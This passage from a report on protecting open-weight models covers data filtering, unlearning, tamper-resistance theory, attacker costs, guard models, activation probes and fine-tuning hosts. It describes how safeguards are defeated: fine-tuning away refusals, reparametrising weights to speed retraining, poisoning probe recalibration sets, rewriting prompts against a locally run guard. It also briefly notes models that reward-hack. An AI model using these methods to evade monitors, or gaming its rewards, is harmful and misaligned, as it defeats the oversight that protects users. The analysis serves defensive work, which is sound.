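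If a model still has hazardous knowledge that it refuses to share, a developer might try to remove that knowledge. Methods that attempt this after training are called unlearning, and their record is poor. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they tend to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

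In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about dual-use biology, research that could serve medicine or weapons, from training data so that models would not learn it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the filtered data and some on ordinary data.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of keywords that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier assesses the content of the remaining documents, so the filter can keep hygiene advice that mentions pathogens but remove instructions for producing them. The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took a day and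 a half on 80 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training.

The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skips the classifier and drops everything the keyword list catches. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training, many of them surely harmless.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning on the same kind of documents they had removed. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which the researchers estimated was more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. They did not compare against TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge, which makes filtering the only approach here with strong reported resistance and no measured loss of general ability.

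Filtering hazardous material out of training data also protects firms that might undo a safeguard by accident, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that neither the model nor the firm's own data contains. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics.

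But filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did poorly on these questions unaided but well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this improvement, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

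That gap is serious now that many models can search the web. It may be smaller than the test suggests, because finding the right paper is harder than reading a passage that contains the answer. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues think models may also search better in fields they know, though they were aware of no direct test on large models.

Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. A virology protocol is precise and appears in few documents, so developers can remove it from the training data. A willingness to insult people or help with fraud doesn't depend on any particular fact, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering toxic text has given less durable results. In cybersecurity, the same knowledge serves attack and defence, and nobody yet knows how well a filter could separate the two uses. Filtering can fail even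 in biology. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering OpenAI tried for its gpt-oss models was ineffective, for reasons that are hard to identify because developers publish little about their filters.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than others of their size, were not trained as assistants, and were tested only on short questions. Their results don't show how much filtering a much larger model would need. A larger model might work out a filtered subject from related ones that the developer would want to keep, such as ordinary microbiology.

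### What theory can promise

All the evidence so far comes from experiments, which can only show that a defence survived the attacks tested. A proof could in principle cover untested attacks too.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues looked for one in the mathematics of training speed. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. The number L measures how sharply the surface can curve. Where it curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so training has to take small steps of about 1/L. For plain gradient descent on a smooth surface, a standard result gives the number of steps k that is enough to reach a point where the slope is at most ε:

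k ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

The term ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to a solution. The defender can do little about this distance, since a pretrained model usually starts close to a good solution for almost any task, so L is the remaining term to change. If L doubles, k quadruples. For the best possible method of this type on a bowl-shaped surface, k grows with the square root of L, so doubling L increases k by about 41%.

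L can be changed without changing what the model does. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gives the same output whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. But the curvature near a solution is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so a step size that works for the first can overshoot badly for the second.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do this to full-size models using a method called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. They pick a few weight matrices and compute the singular values of each, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a chosen number, which turns a matrix W into W′, and then inserts an extra layer C such that C · W′ = W, so the model's answers stay the same. Modifying ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under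 15 seconds.

Their main theorem is that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix times factors that depend on the neighbouring layers and on how well the layers' directions line up. It assumes that part of the curvature can be written as a product of matrices with the chosen one in the middle, which is true of standard architectures. The bound can be weak if the layers line up badly. They therefore prove that a defender can raise L, and with it the standard bounds on training time. Those bounds give the number of steps that is enough in the worst case, so a lucky attacker may need fewer.

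The same paper also proves that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can get around a broad class of defences that work by controlling training speed, including its own method, SpecDef. The attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and the increase in size is only linear. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that protection against determined attackers will have to come from something other than slowing training down.

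They still see a use for such methods against accidental misuse. But SpecDef slows training on any data, so it would hinder the firm fine-tuning on appointment calls as much as someone fine-tuning on hazardous text. That makes it impractical for a developer who wants third parties to build on a model.

A second theoretical result is relevant to filtering and unlearning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing information guarantees that an attacker will need many steps. They measured information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent.

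The argument relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce the same function. For example, if a model multiplies two weights together, they can be 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Rewriting the weights this way changes how fast the model retrains but not how much information it has about the hazard. Suppose somebody guarantees that any model with less than a given amount of this information takes at least B steps to retrain. The guarantee has to hold for every version of the weights, so B can't exceed the number of steps the fastest version takes.

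They then construct a model for which that time is very short. Its lower layers still compute useful features of the input, but its last layer is set to give the same output for every input, so the output contains no information about the right answer. In a special case of this construction, one step of training restores the ability.

The proof rules out certifying a model as tamper-resistant solely by measuring how little information it reveals about a subject. It doesn't prove that durable safeguards are impossible. A guarantee could still hold if somebody showed that every version of a model is slow to retrain, or tied that information to the way an attack proceeds.

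Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each model for 293 steps on hazardous biology questions, with and without first changing its weights in a way that takes little compute and leaves its answers the same. Without the change, the model trained on strongly filtered data reached 58.5% on the questions it was training on, and the model trained on unfiltered data reached 68.9%. With the change, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different setting of the change slowed the unfiltered model so much that it took longer than the filtered one to reach 60%.

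The paper concludes that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect", which is stronger than its results support. On questions held back from training, which are a better sign of real knowledge, the altered filtered model reached 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. With three runs of each, that gap is uncertain, but it hasn't clearly closed. The paper also compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form, although by its own argument the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. And 293 steps is a small fraction of the 10,000 in the original test. The result is still a good reason to treat the 10,000-step figure as specific to the attack that produced it.

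### What an attacker would pay

Steps are an awkward measure for anyone deciding whether to release a model, so it helps to turn them into money. Suppose that each step takes 5 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs, and that a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent. Then 10,000 steps cost:

10,000 × 5 seconds = 50,000 seconds, or about 13.9 hours

13.9 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 111 GPU-hours

111 GPU-hours × $3 ≈ $333

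These prices are illustrative, and a larger model would cost more per step. But overcoming the strongest resistance anyone has reported would take a few hundred dollars of computing. The 500 steps in most of the TAR tests cost about $17, which fits the "tens of dollars" that Casper and colleagues mention. An attacker who doesn't know the right settings and runs the full 10,000 steps 40 times would spend about $13,300. At these prices, a defence would have to withstand 30 million steps before computing alone cost a million dollars. O'Brien and colleagues similarly say of their own result that a person equipped to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

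O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder part. Creating even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Someone who wanted to teach a filtered model real weapons knowledge would have to find or write accurate text, which they guess could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial expert help. The attacker would also have to judge whether the retrained model's answers were right, which takes much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace, and a mistake in a laboratory has worse consequences than a failed training run. Nobody has measured how the quality of such data affects the result, so the size of this barrier is mostly a guess.

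The barrier also protects only models that lack the knowledge an attacker wants. If a model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the attacker can remove the refusals without any expert text, as the ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues showed.

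## Can a developer's filters protect models that others run?

A filter that reads only text doesn't depend on the main model's weights, so a developer can give deployers one that still works after fine-tuning. How much protection it adds depends on how well it suits the deployer's rules and traffic, and on whether anyone acts on its alarms.

### A filter that works from a written policy

The best-documented example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that OpenAI fine-tuned from its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI released them in October 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

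An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It never receives the written policy behind the labels, so a change of policy means retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes another approach, first built for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a reasoning model policies to apply and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing.

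The published models work the same way. Suppose the booking firm doesn't want its assistant to give advice about medication. It writes a policy that defines such advice, lists what is still allowed, such as telling a patient to ask the dentist, and gives examples. For each message, the firm's software sends the policy and the message to the guard model, which returns its reasoning and a verdict. The software then blocks the message, passes it to a person or lets it through. If the guard flags too many harmless questions, the firm can read the reasoning, rewrite the policy and try again the same day.

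OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner and with general-purpose models. In the first test below, the model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The other two columns give F1 scores on public datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags):

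F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

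The scores in the first column understate the models' accuracy on each policy. If each test had combined five policies and the errors were independent, 46% would mean about 86% accuracy on each one. The special training raised scores a good deal on this test but by only 2 to 4 points on the public datasets. OpenAI kept a better tool for itself, at least for applying several policies at once. The smaller published model does nearly as well as the larger one, which needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one fits in 16, according to TechInformed.

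Even the smaller model takes a lot of compute to run as a filter. It has 21 billion parameters, more than many of the models a deployer might want to protect, and it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Deployers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI doesn't run Safety Reasoner on everything, and it says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. It also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, which could mislead a firm that reads the reasoning to debug its policy.

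The content being checked may also include an attacker's attempt to override the filter's policy. OpenAI recommends putting the policy in a developer message and the content in a user message. In a chat test where a user message tried to override a standing instruction, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b followed the standing instruction 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. The test didn't involve classification, so it doesn't measure how often hostile text would change a verdict, but the result is a reason to test the filter on such text before relying on it.

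The deployer does this work largely alone. OpenAI doesn't help others set up or debug the copies they run. It accepts bug reports for its own reference code and directs other questions to public discussion pages.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard with advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. A deployer still has to adapt them and work out which of its users are teenagers.

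### Choosing among open guard models

Outside tests of gpt-oss-safeguard disagree with each other, probably in part because the model has no default policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper about a competing guard model, had to supply its own policy to test OpenAI's. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and reported that some of the larger ones, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, missed up to 75% of unsafe content. A Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters caught 84%. But the benchmark counted profanity, for instance, as unsafe, so a guard whose policy allows swearing would score badly without making any mistake.

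Jeremie Ponak works with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that publishes free safety software and runs a community around open guard models. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak explains that a guard can score well on a benchmark because the judgment it learned in training happens to match the tester's rules, and then fail a deployer with different rules. Most open guard models that joined the community or came out in 2026 accept a custom policy, so this problem affects nearly anyone choosing one now.

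The main alternatives to gpt-oss-safeguard differ in cost and in how closely they can follow such a policy:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, is a family of classifiers for conversations with AI. The latest version, with 12 billion parameters, also handles images.
- Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, the smallest with only 0.6 billion parameters. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that it supports 119 languages and dialects. It can check an answer while the main model is still writing it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to pass.
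- Granite Guardian, from IBM, takes criteria that the deployer writes and returns yes or no, with or without reasoning first.
- PolicyLM, from Musubi Labs, generates no text at all. It returns a probability for each category in the deployer's policy, which makes it fast enough for live chat.

Deployers who choose PolicyLM for its speed give up some precision in how it applies their policy. According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a page about the 1-billion-parameter version, the model relies mostly on the content being judged and doesn't apply each clause of the policy closely, so changing one rule may not change the verdict. The page recommends using the model for "triage, not authority" and keeping a person or a stronger model involved in decisions such as bans.

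ROOST and Musubi published a guide to these choices in October 2026, when a larger PolicyLM with 1.7 billion parameters joined the community. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) summarises the guide. It recommends checking how accurate a model is on the deployer's own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. It also covers routing, including when to pass a decision from a small model to a larger one and when a single model is enough. Published scores can't show how accurate a model is on a deployer's own policy, so the booking firm would do better to label a few hundred of its own messages and run two or three guards on them.

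### Why a text filter carries over

Fine-tuning the main model can't change how a text filter classifies a given message, but it can change which messages the filter receives. A prompt filter still checks messages from the same users, but an answer filter may have to check more harmful answers, perhaps in a style that its training didn't cover.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a prompt filter called Jev on a model that refuses little. The filter reduced the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 527 of 720 (73.2%) to 17 (2.4%), but it also raised the refusal rate for safe prompts that merely sound alarming from 1.2% to 10.8%. Of the 17 harmful prompts still answered, 2 were among the 520 from AdvBench, a well-known collection of blunt requests, and 15 were among the other 200, which had closely matched safe counterparts.

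Subtler requests are much harder to catch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, as published, caught only about 5% of one set of harmful requests that a model had answered. Fine-tuning the guard raised that to 90%, but even with the more careful of two training recipes, it flagged 13% of safe prompts that sound alarming, up from 1.6%.

This finding means that a guard adds less protection than its test scores suggest when the model's refusals are intact, because both layers stop the same requests. The overlap is more useful after fine-tuning. If the booking assistant no longer refuses blunt requests, a guard that catches them replaces the lost refusals. The guard does little to stop requests that would have got past the original model.

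Guard models can also fail on unfamiliar wording. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. A deployer in a specialised field can expect accuracy to fall below the published figure, though perhaps not by as much.

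### Why a detector of activations may not

Some detectors read the main model's internal activations instead of its text. The usual kind, a linear probe, is cheap because the main model has already computed the numbers it needs. It turns the activations for a prompt x into a list of numbers z(x) and computes a score:

s(x) = w · z(x) + b

The weights w and the offset b come from training on harmful and harmless prompts. The probe flags a prompt x when its score s(x) reaches a threshold T, which the deployer might set so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. Fine-tuning the model changes the activations a prompt produces, so the prompt's score changes while T stays the same.

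A small shift in scores can make a filter's threshold unsuitable. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags about 9%. If it lowers every score by 1, the threshold flags about 0.04%, and many harmful prompts also fall below it. Neither shift changes how often harmful prompts score above harmless ones, so a measure based only on this ranking, such as the commonly used AUROC, would not detect the problem.

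Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this pattern in real models. They trained probes on one public version of a model, set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to a later version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC barely changed. In the case where false alarms fell, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. A deployer might well have mistaken the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

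Those were mostly developers' own releases, but the researchers also fine-tuned a model themselves. After 25 or 100 steps of training on everyday instructions, the false-alarm rate had changed little, reaching at most 1.6 times the target. The same number of steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, pushed it to more than ten times the target at the worst-affected layers. Someone trying to repair a model's refusals could therefore raise its probe's false-alarm rate more than someone fine-tuning it for a task.

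How well a probe works after fine-tuning also depends on which token it reads. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied unchanged probes to 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. In those models, a probe that read the activations at the last token of the user's request missed at most 3% of harmful requests. A probe that read a few tokens later, at the last token before the answer, missed a median of 39%. The models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but fine-tuning had weakened the step from that distinction to a refusal. Reading at the end of the request therefore looks safer for a developer who wants to publish a probe with a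 model.

The position of the tokens a probe reads may partly explain why studies disagree about how much probes degrade when a model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, read the last token of the formatted prompt and found that AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after low-rank fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after the weights were compressed to lower precision. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight tokens of plain prompts and found almost no loss when a model's successor replaced it. But the studies also differed in their models, training and test prompts. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they weren't good filters even though they survived the change.

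Recalibration often takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. In the nine comparisons where they tried this, the false-alarm rate returned to within a few per cent of its target, and the process required no new labels. A developer could publish such prompts along with the probe, though the prompts would need to resemble the deployer's traffic.

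The list of harmless prompts used for recalibration has to be protected from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so slipping ten very harmful prompts into the list can push the threshold too high. When the researchers did this, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Recalibration also recovers less accuracy when the model itself has been maliciously altered. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), recalibrating on harmless prompts raised probes' average accuracy from 60% to 71% on models compromised by fine-tuning on a few samples, where guessing would give 50%.

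### False alarms, and what a second stage does about them

Even a good filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a deployer receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

100 × 90% = 90 true alarms

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 false alarms

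On the deployer's traffic, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Benchmark scores don't show this because harmful examples make up a much larger share of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat's test set are toxic. Most test sets have a higher share. In a million requests with 7% harmful, the same filter would raise 63,000 true alarms and 9,300 false ones, for an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.02 on the deployer's traffic.

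If the software blocks every message the filter flags, it turns away about 10,000 people with ordinary questions. If it sends those messages to human reviewers instead, they have to read 10,089 messages to find 90.

A second, more thorough filter can check only the messages the first one flags. Suppose it also catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% rate allows for these harmless messages being harder than average to classify, since the first filter has already wrongly flagged them.

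90 × 90% = 81 true alarms

9,999 × 5% ≈ 500 false alarms

Now one alarm in seven is real, and one person could read all the alarms in a few days. The second guard runs on about 1% of the traffic. If it costs 100 times as much per message as the first, running both costs about twice as much as running the first alone. Running the second on all the traffic would cost 100 times as much as running the first alone.

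Adding the second guard means nine more requests are missed, because it can only remove alarms. A deployer can catch some of these by making the first filter more sensitive. If that filter caught 99% and wrongly flagged 5%, the pair would raise 89 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones, and would cost about six times as much to run as the first filter alone. OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall pick out anything on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it.

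These figures hold only if the two guards make different mistakes. A second guard built from the same model and trained on similar labels may misclassify the same messages, and would then remove fewer false alarms than the figures suggest.

Guards also take time to run. Artificial Analysis, which compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA and included NVIDIA's own, calls a guard "a tax on every request". A deployer can often hide the delay from checking a prompt by running the check while the main model starts work, but checking the answer may mean holding text back until the guard has checked it. OpenAI sometimes sends the answer while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, then steps in if Safety Reasoner finds a problem.

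### What a deployer can't download

ROOST also publishes tools for acting on verdicts. Coop is a console where people review flagged content, and Osprey is an engine that applies rules automatically. ROOST's *Open by Design* explains that such tools provide the means to detect, label and route content, but don't include the signals specific to one platform. A clinic that uses Coop to review alarms also has to find its own reviewer.

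The developer of a closed service can see traffic from many customers, and that ability is harder to replace. OpenAI doesn't have it for gpt-oss, because it doesn't receive the data that people send to copies they run themselves, unless they choose to share it. OpenAI does have a form for reporting harmful output, but it depends on someone noticing the output and choosing to report it.

Threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of who is attacking and how, goes out of date. A developer can put some of it into a new policy or a new version of a guard, but each deployer has to install the update, and attackers can download it too. Attackers can also run the guard on their own computers and rewrite a prompt until it passes, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. On a closed service, those attempts would appear in the developer's logs, and the developer might close the attacker's account.

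Finally, deployers decide, in OpenAI's words, "how, if at all" to use the guard's verdicts, and those who run the model themselves can leave the guard off. But a host that runs the model for its customers can keep a filter on even if the customers object.

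## What changes when a company hosts the fine-tuned model?

A host that trains and runs a customer's model on its own computers can turn the customer away, inspect the training data, test the model, monitor how people use it and shut it down. A developer gives up nearly all of these controls when it publishes weights. But the host keeps these controls only while the weights stay on its machines, and several hosts let customers take them elsewhere.

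A company that hosts fine-tuning has much more control than one that only rents out GPUs. The owner of a rented machine can see that it is busy but usually not what it is training, whereas a fine-tuning service receives the training data and carries out every update itself. One such service is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab. Customers direct the training through Python calls, while the company allocates GPUs and manages the saved copies of the model (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The models range from small ones to Qwen-235B-A22B, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the addition of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Few organisations could fine-tune a model that large on their own machines, so hosts probably have more influence over the largest open models than over small ones.

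### One job, from sign-up to suspension

Suppose the booking firm uses Tinker to fine-tune a model for its appointment calls. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) requires each user to have an account with accurate details, and the firm must confirm that it isn't on a sanctions list or based in an embargoed country. The terms don't mention vetting what a customer plans to build. Account checks deter people who don't want to be traced and make a later ban somewhat more effective, but they miss anyone with a convincing false identity. They also don't prevent the booking firm, which has given its real identity, from damaging the model's safeguards by accident.

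The firm then uploads its data. The terms make the customer responsible for that data and give the host "the right (but not the obligation)" to review it, by software or by hand. They forbid uploading health information and transmitting malicious code. Calls to a dentist probably contain health information, and a security firm's malware reports could contain malicious code, so two legitimate customers might break the rules before training starts. These rules protect patients and the host's systems, but they have little to do with whether the finished model will still refuse harmful requests.

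When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that it would screen all training data with its moderation API and a second system based on GPT-4. The ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues worked through the same service that year, and Casper and colleagues note that several other demonstrations of tampering also used fine-tuning APIs. Someone who can guess what a screen flags can often write data that gets past it. Even a perfect screen would not prevent the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data can do to a model's safeguards, because such data contains nothing harmful to detect.

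A more ambitious screen looks at how a model responds to the data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes how this works. The company hosting the model runs the fine-tuning examples through a model whose internal patterns researchers have already labelled, looks for concepts that the customer didn't mean to affect, and traces them to particular examples. Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had done something similar with Ai2's published training materials. Goodfire predicted how preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, would change a model's behaviour, and traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples. A hosting company could apply this to the data its customer uploads, but it couldn't trace a problem to the developer's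 original training data unless the developer had published that data.

During training, a host can restrict which models customers may change, how many steps they may run and what the training rewards. Tinker leaves most of these choices to the customer. It saves copies of the model during a run, and according to SiliconANGLE, customers can send test prompts to a model while it is training. The booking firm could therefore put fifty harmful requests to its model every hundred steps and go back to the last copy that refused them. If the firm thought to do this, it would catch a gradual loss of refusals early and at little expense.

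The host can next check the model when training ends. According to its fine-tuning guide as of 2025, OpenAI tested every finished model in 13 safety categories and blocked deployment if too many answers in any category failed. A booking assistant that had stopped refusing harmful requests would probably fail this test. Thinking Machines makes no comparable promise. Under its terms, any evaluation done through the service is for the customer's information only.

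Tests like these can miss rare failures. A model that complies with one harmful request in a hundred has about a 13% chance of answering 200 test questions without a single failure:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

They can also miss emergent misalignment, which may appear only in answers to innocent questions. A host is well placed to look for both problems because it has the original and fine-tuned models and can ask each the same questions.

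Once the assistant is answering patients, the host can put guard models around it and keep logs. It can also read the model's activations, which a filter from an outside company usually can't do. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its task to earn a reward, and probes that detect the signal in real time. Fine-tuning can make a probe's threshold inaccurate, but the host knows when each model changed and can reset the threshold after every fine-tuning job. With low-rank fine-tuning, the host can instead leave out the customer's correction, BA, and run the incoming prompt through the original model, where the old threshold still applies. This takes one extra pass over the prompt and would help catch harmful requests, but not harmful answers to innocent ones.

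A host with many customers can also notice an attack spread across several accounts, with some loss of privacy for customers. The contract determines how the host may use what it finds. Thinking Machines may review customers' content to check that they are following the rules, but it promises not to use that content to develop or improve its technology. On a plain reading, it could ban a customer for an attack but couldn't train a new filter on the attack data. Anthropic, by contrast, responded to the attack on Fable 5 with a new classifier.

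The last step is suspension, which Thinking Machines can impose immediately if a customer's use breaks the rules, creates a security risk or exposes someone to legal liability, among other reasons. It promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. For a model that runs solely on Tinker, suspension is as effective as closing an account on a closed service. It doesn't undo harm done before anyone noticed or remove copies the customer has already downloaded.

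### What hosts require, and who keeps the weights

The services differ most in whether checks run automatically or only when a customer requests them. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a cloud filtering service, can check text from any model, including one that runs outside Amazon. A customer chooses which categories to block, how strict to be and which topics to forbid, then sends each prompt or answer to Amazon and gets a verdict. Amazon cannot make the customer act on the verdict or keep sending text. In 2025, Together AI, which runs and fine-tunes open models, offered a simpler option that let a customer name a moderation model in a request, which Together would then use to check the output.

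| Service | Built in or required | Left to the customer or the company's discretion | Can customers take the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Accurate account details, acceptable use policy | Review of data and use, safety tests, filters | Yes, for open models that the company lists |
| OpenAI fine-tuning (2025) | Screening of data, safety test before deployment | Further tests and filters | No |
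| Together AI (2025) | Terms of service | Moderation model | Yes |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Nothing specific to the customer's model | Choice of filters and what to do with a verdict | Not applicable; the service only checks text |
| Thinking Machines' free research API | Acceptable use policy | Removal of models at any time | No, and customers may not fine-tune them |

The table lists commitments, so it may understate what some companies do. For example, Thinking Machines could be reviewing a lot of data it has no duty to review. But customers and regulators can only count on the checks a company has committed to.

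The right-hand column matters most for a person who means harm. Tinker's terms let customers download certain open models together with any changes they have made. A customer who leaves in good standing normally has 30 days to collect stored weights, while one expelled for breaking the rules isn't promised that period. Someone planning misuse would probably download the weights before being expelled. If the training was low-rank, they would only need the small correction file, since the original model is public.

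Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights the company publishes and any modified version of them, wherever they run. When people run the weights on their own machines, the company can't see whether they comply, so it can enforce the policy legally but no longer technically.

There are good reasons to let customers export a fine-tuned model. The booking firm may want to change hosts if prices rise, or keep patients' conversations on its own computers. A ban on export would also achieve little for most open models, because a customer could download the original from Hugging Face and repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere. It achieves more when the original weights are private. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) names hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage before a full release, which makes sense only if customers can't download the result. The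 company's service terms allow for this by excluding its own models from the downloadable weights unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

When a model is already public, a host's rules mainly affect customers who want to stay and those who can't afford the hardware to run it themselves. A strict host may lose the customers it most needs to watch. It can still prevent a great deal of accidental damage, because customers like the booking firm have no reason to look for a host that doesn't test their models.

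### Defences that need control of training

A host that runs the training can accept or reject a job, change the training so that the model is less likely to lose its safeguards, and repair the model afterwards.

The simplest change is to mix examples of good refusals into the customer's data. These examples supply the missing penalty for forgetting how to refuse:

L = L_task + λ · L_safety

L_task is the loss on the customer's own examples, L_safety is the loss on the added safety examples, and λ sets how much L_safety counts. The booking assistant would then practise declining requests for ransomware while it learned to make appointments. Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo that this helps only partly. A host could use a larger and more varied set of safety examples than most customers could collect, and could include harmless requests that sound alarming so that the assistant didn't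 become too cautious.

Another approach limits how far training can move the model. Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues tested one version in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, presented at a conference in 2025. Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so the method protects those tokens most. For each token in a training answer, let r be the probability that the model now gives it divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The method multiplies the usual training signal for that token by

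w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

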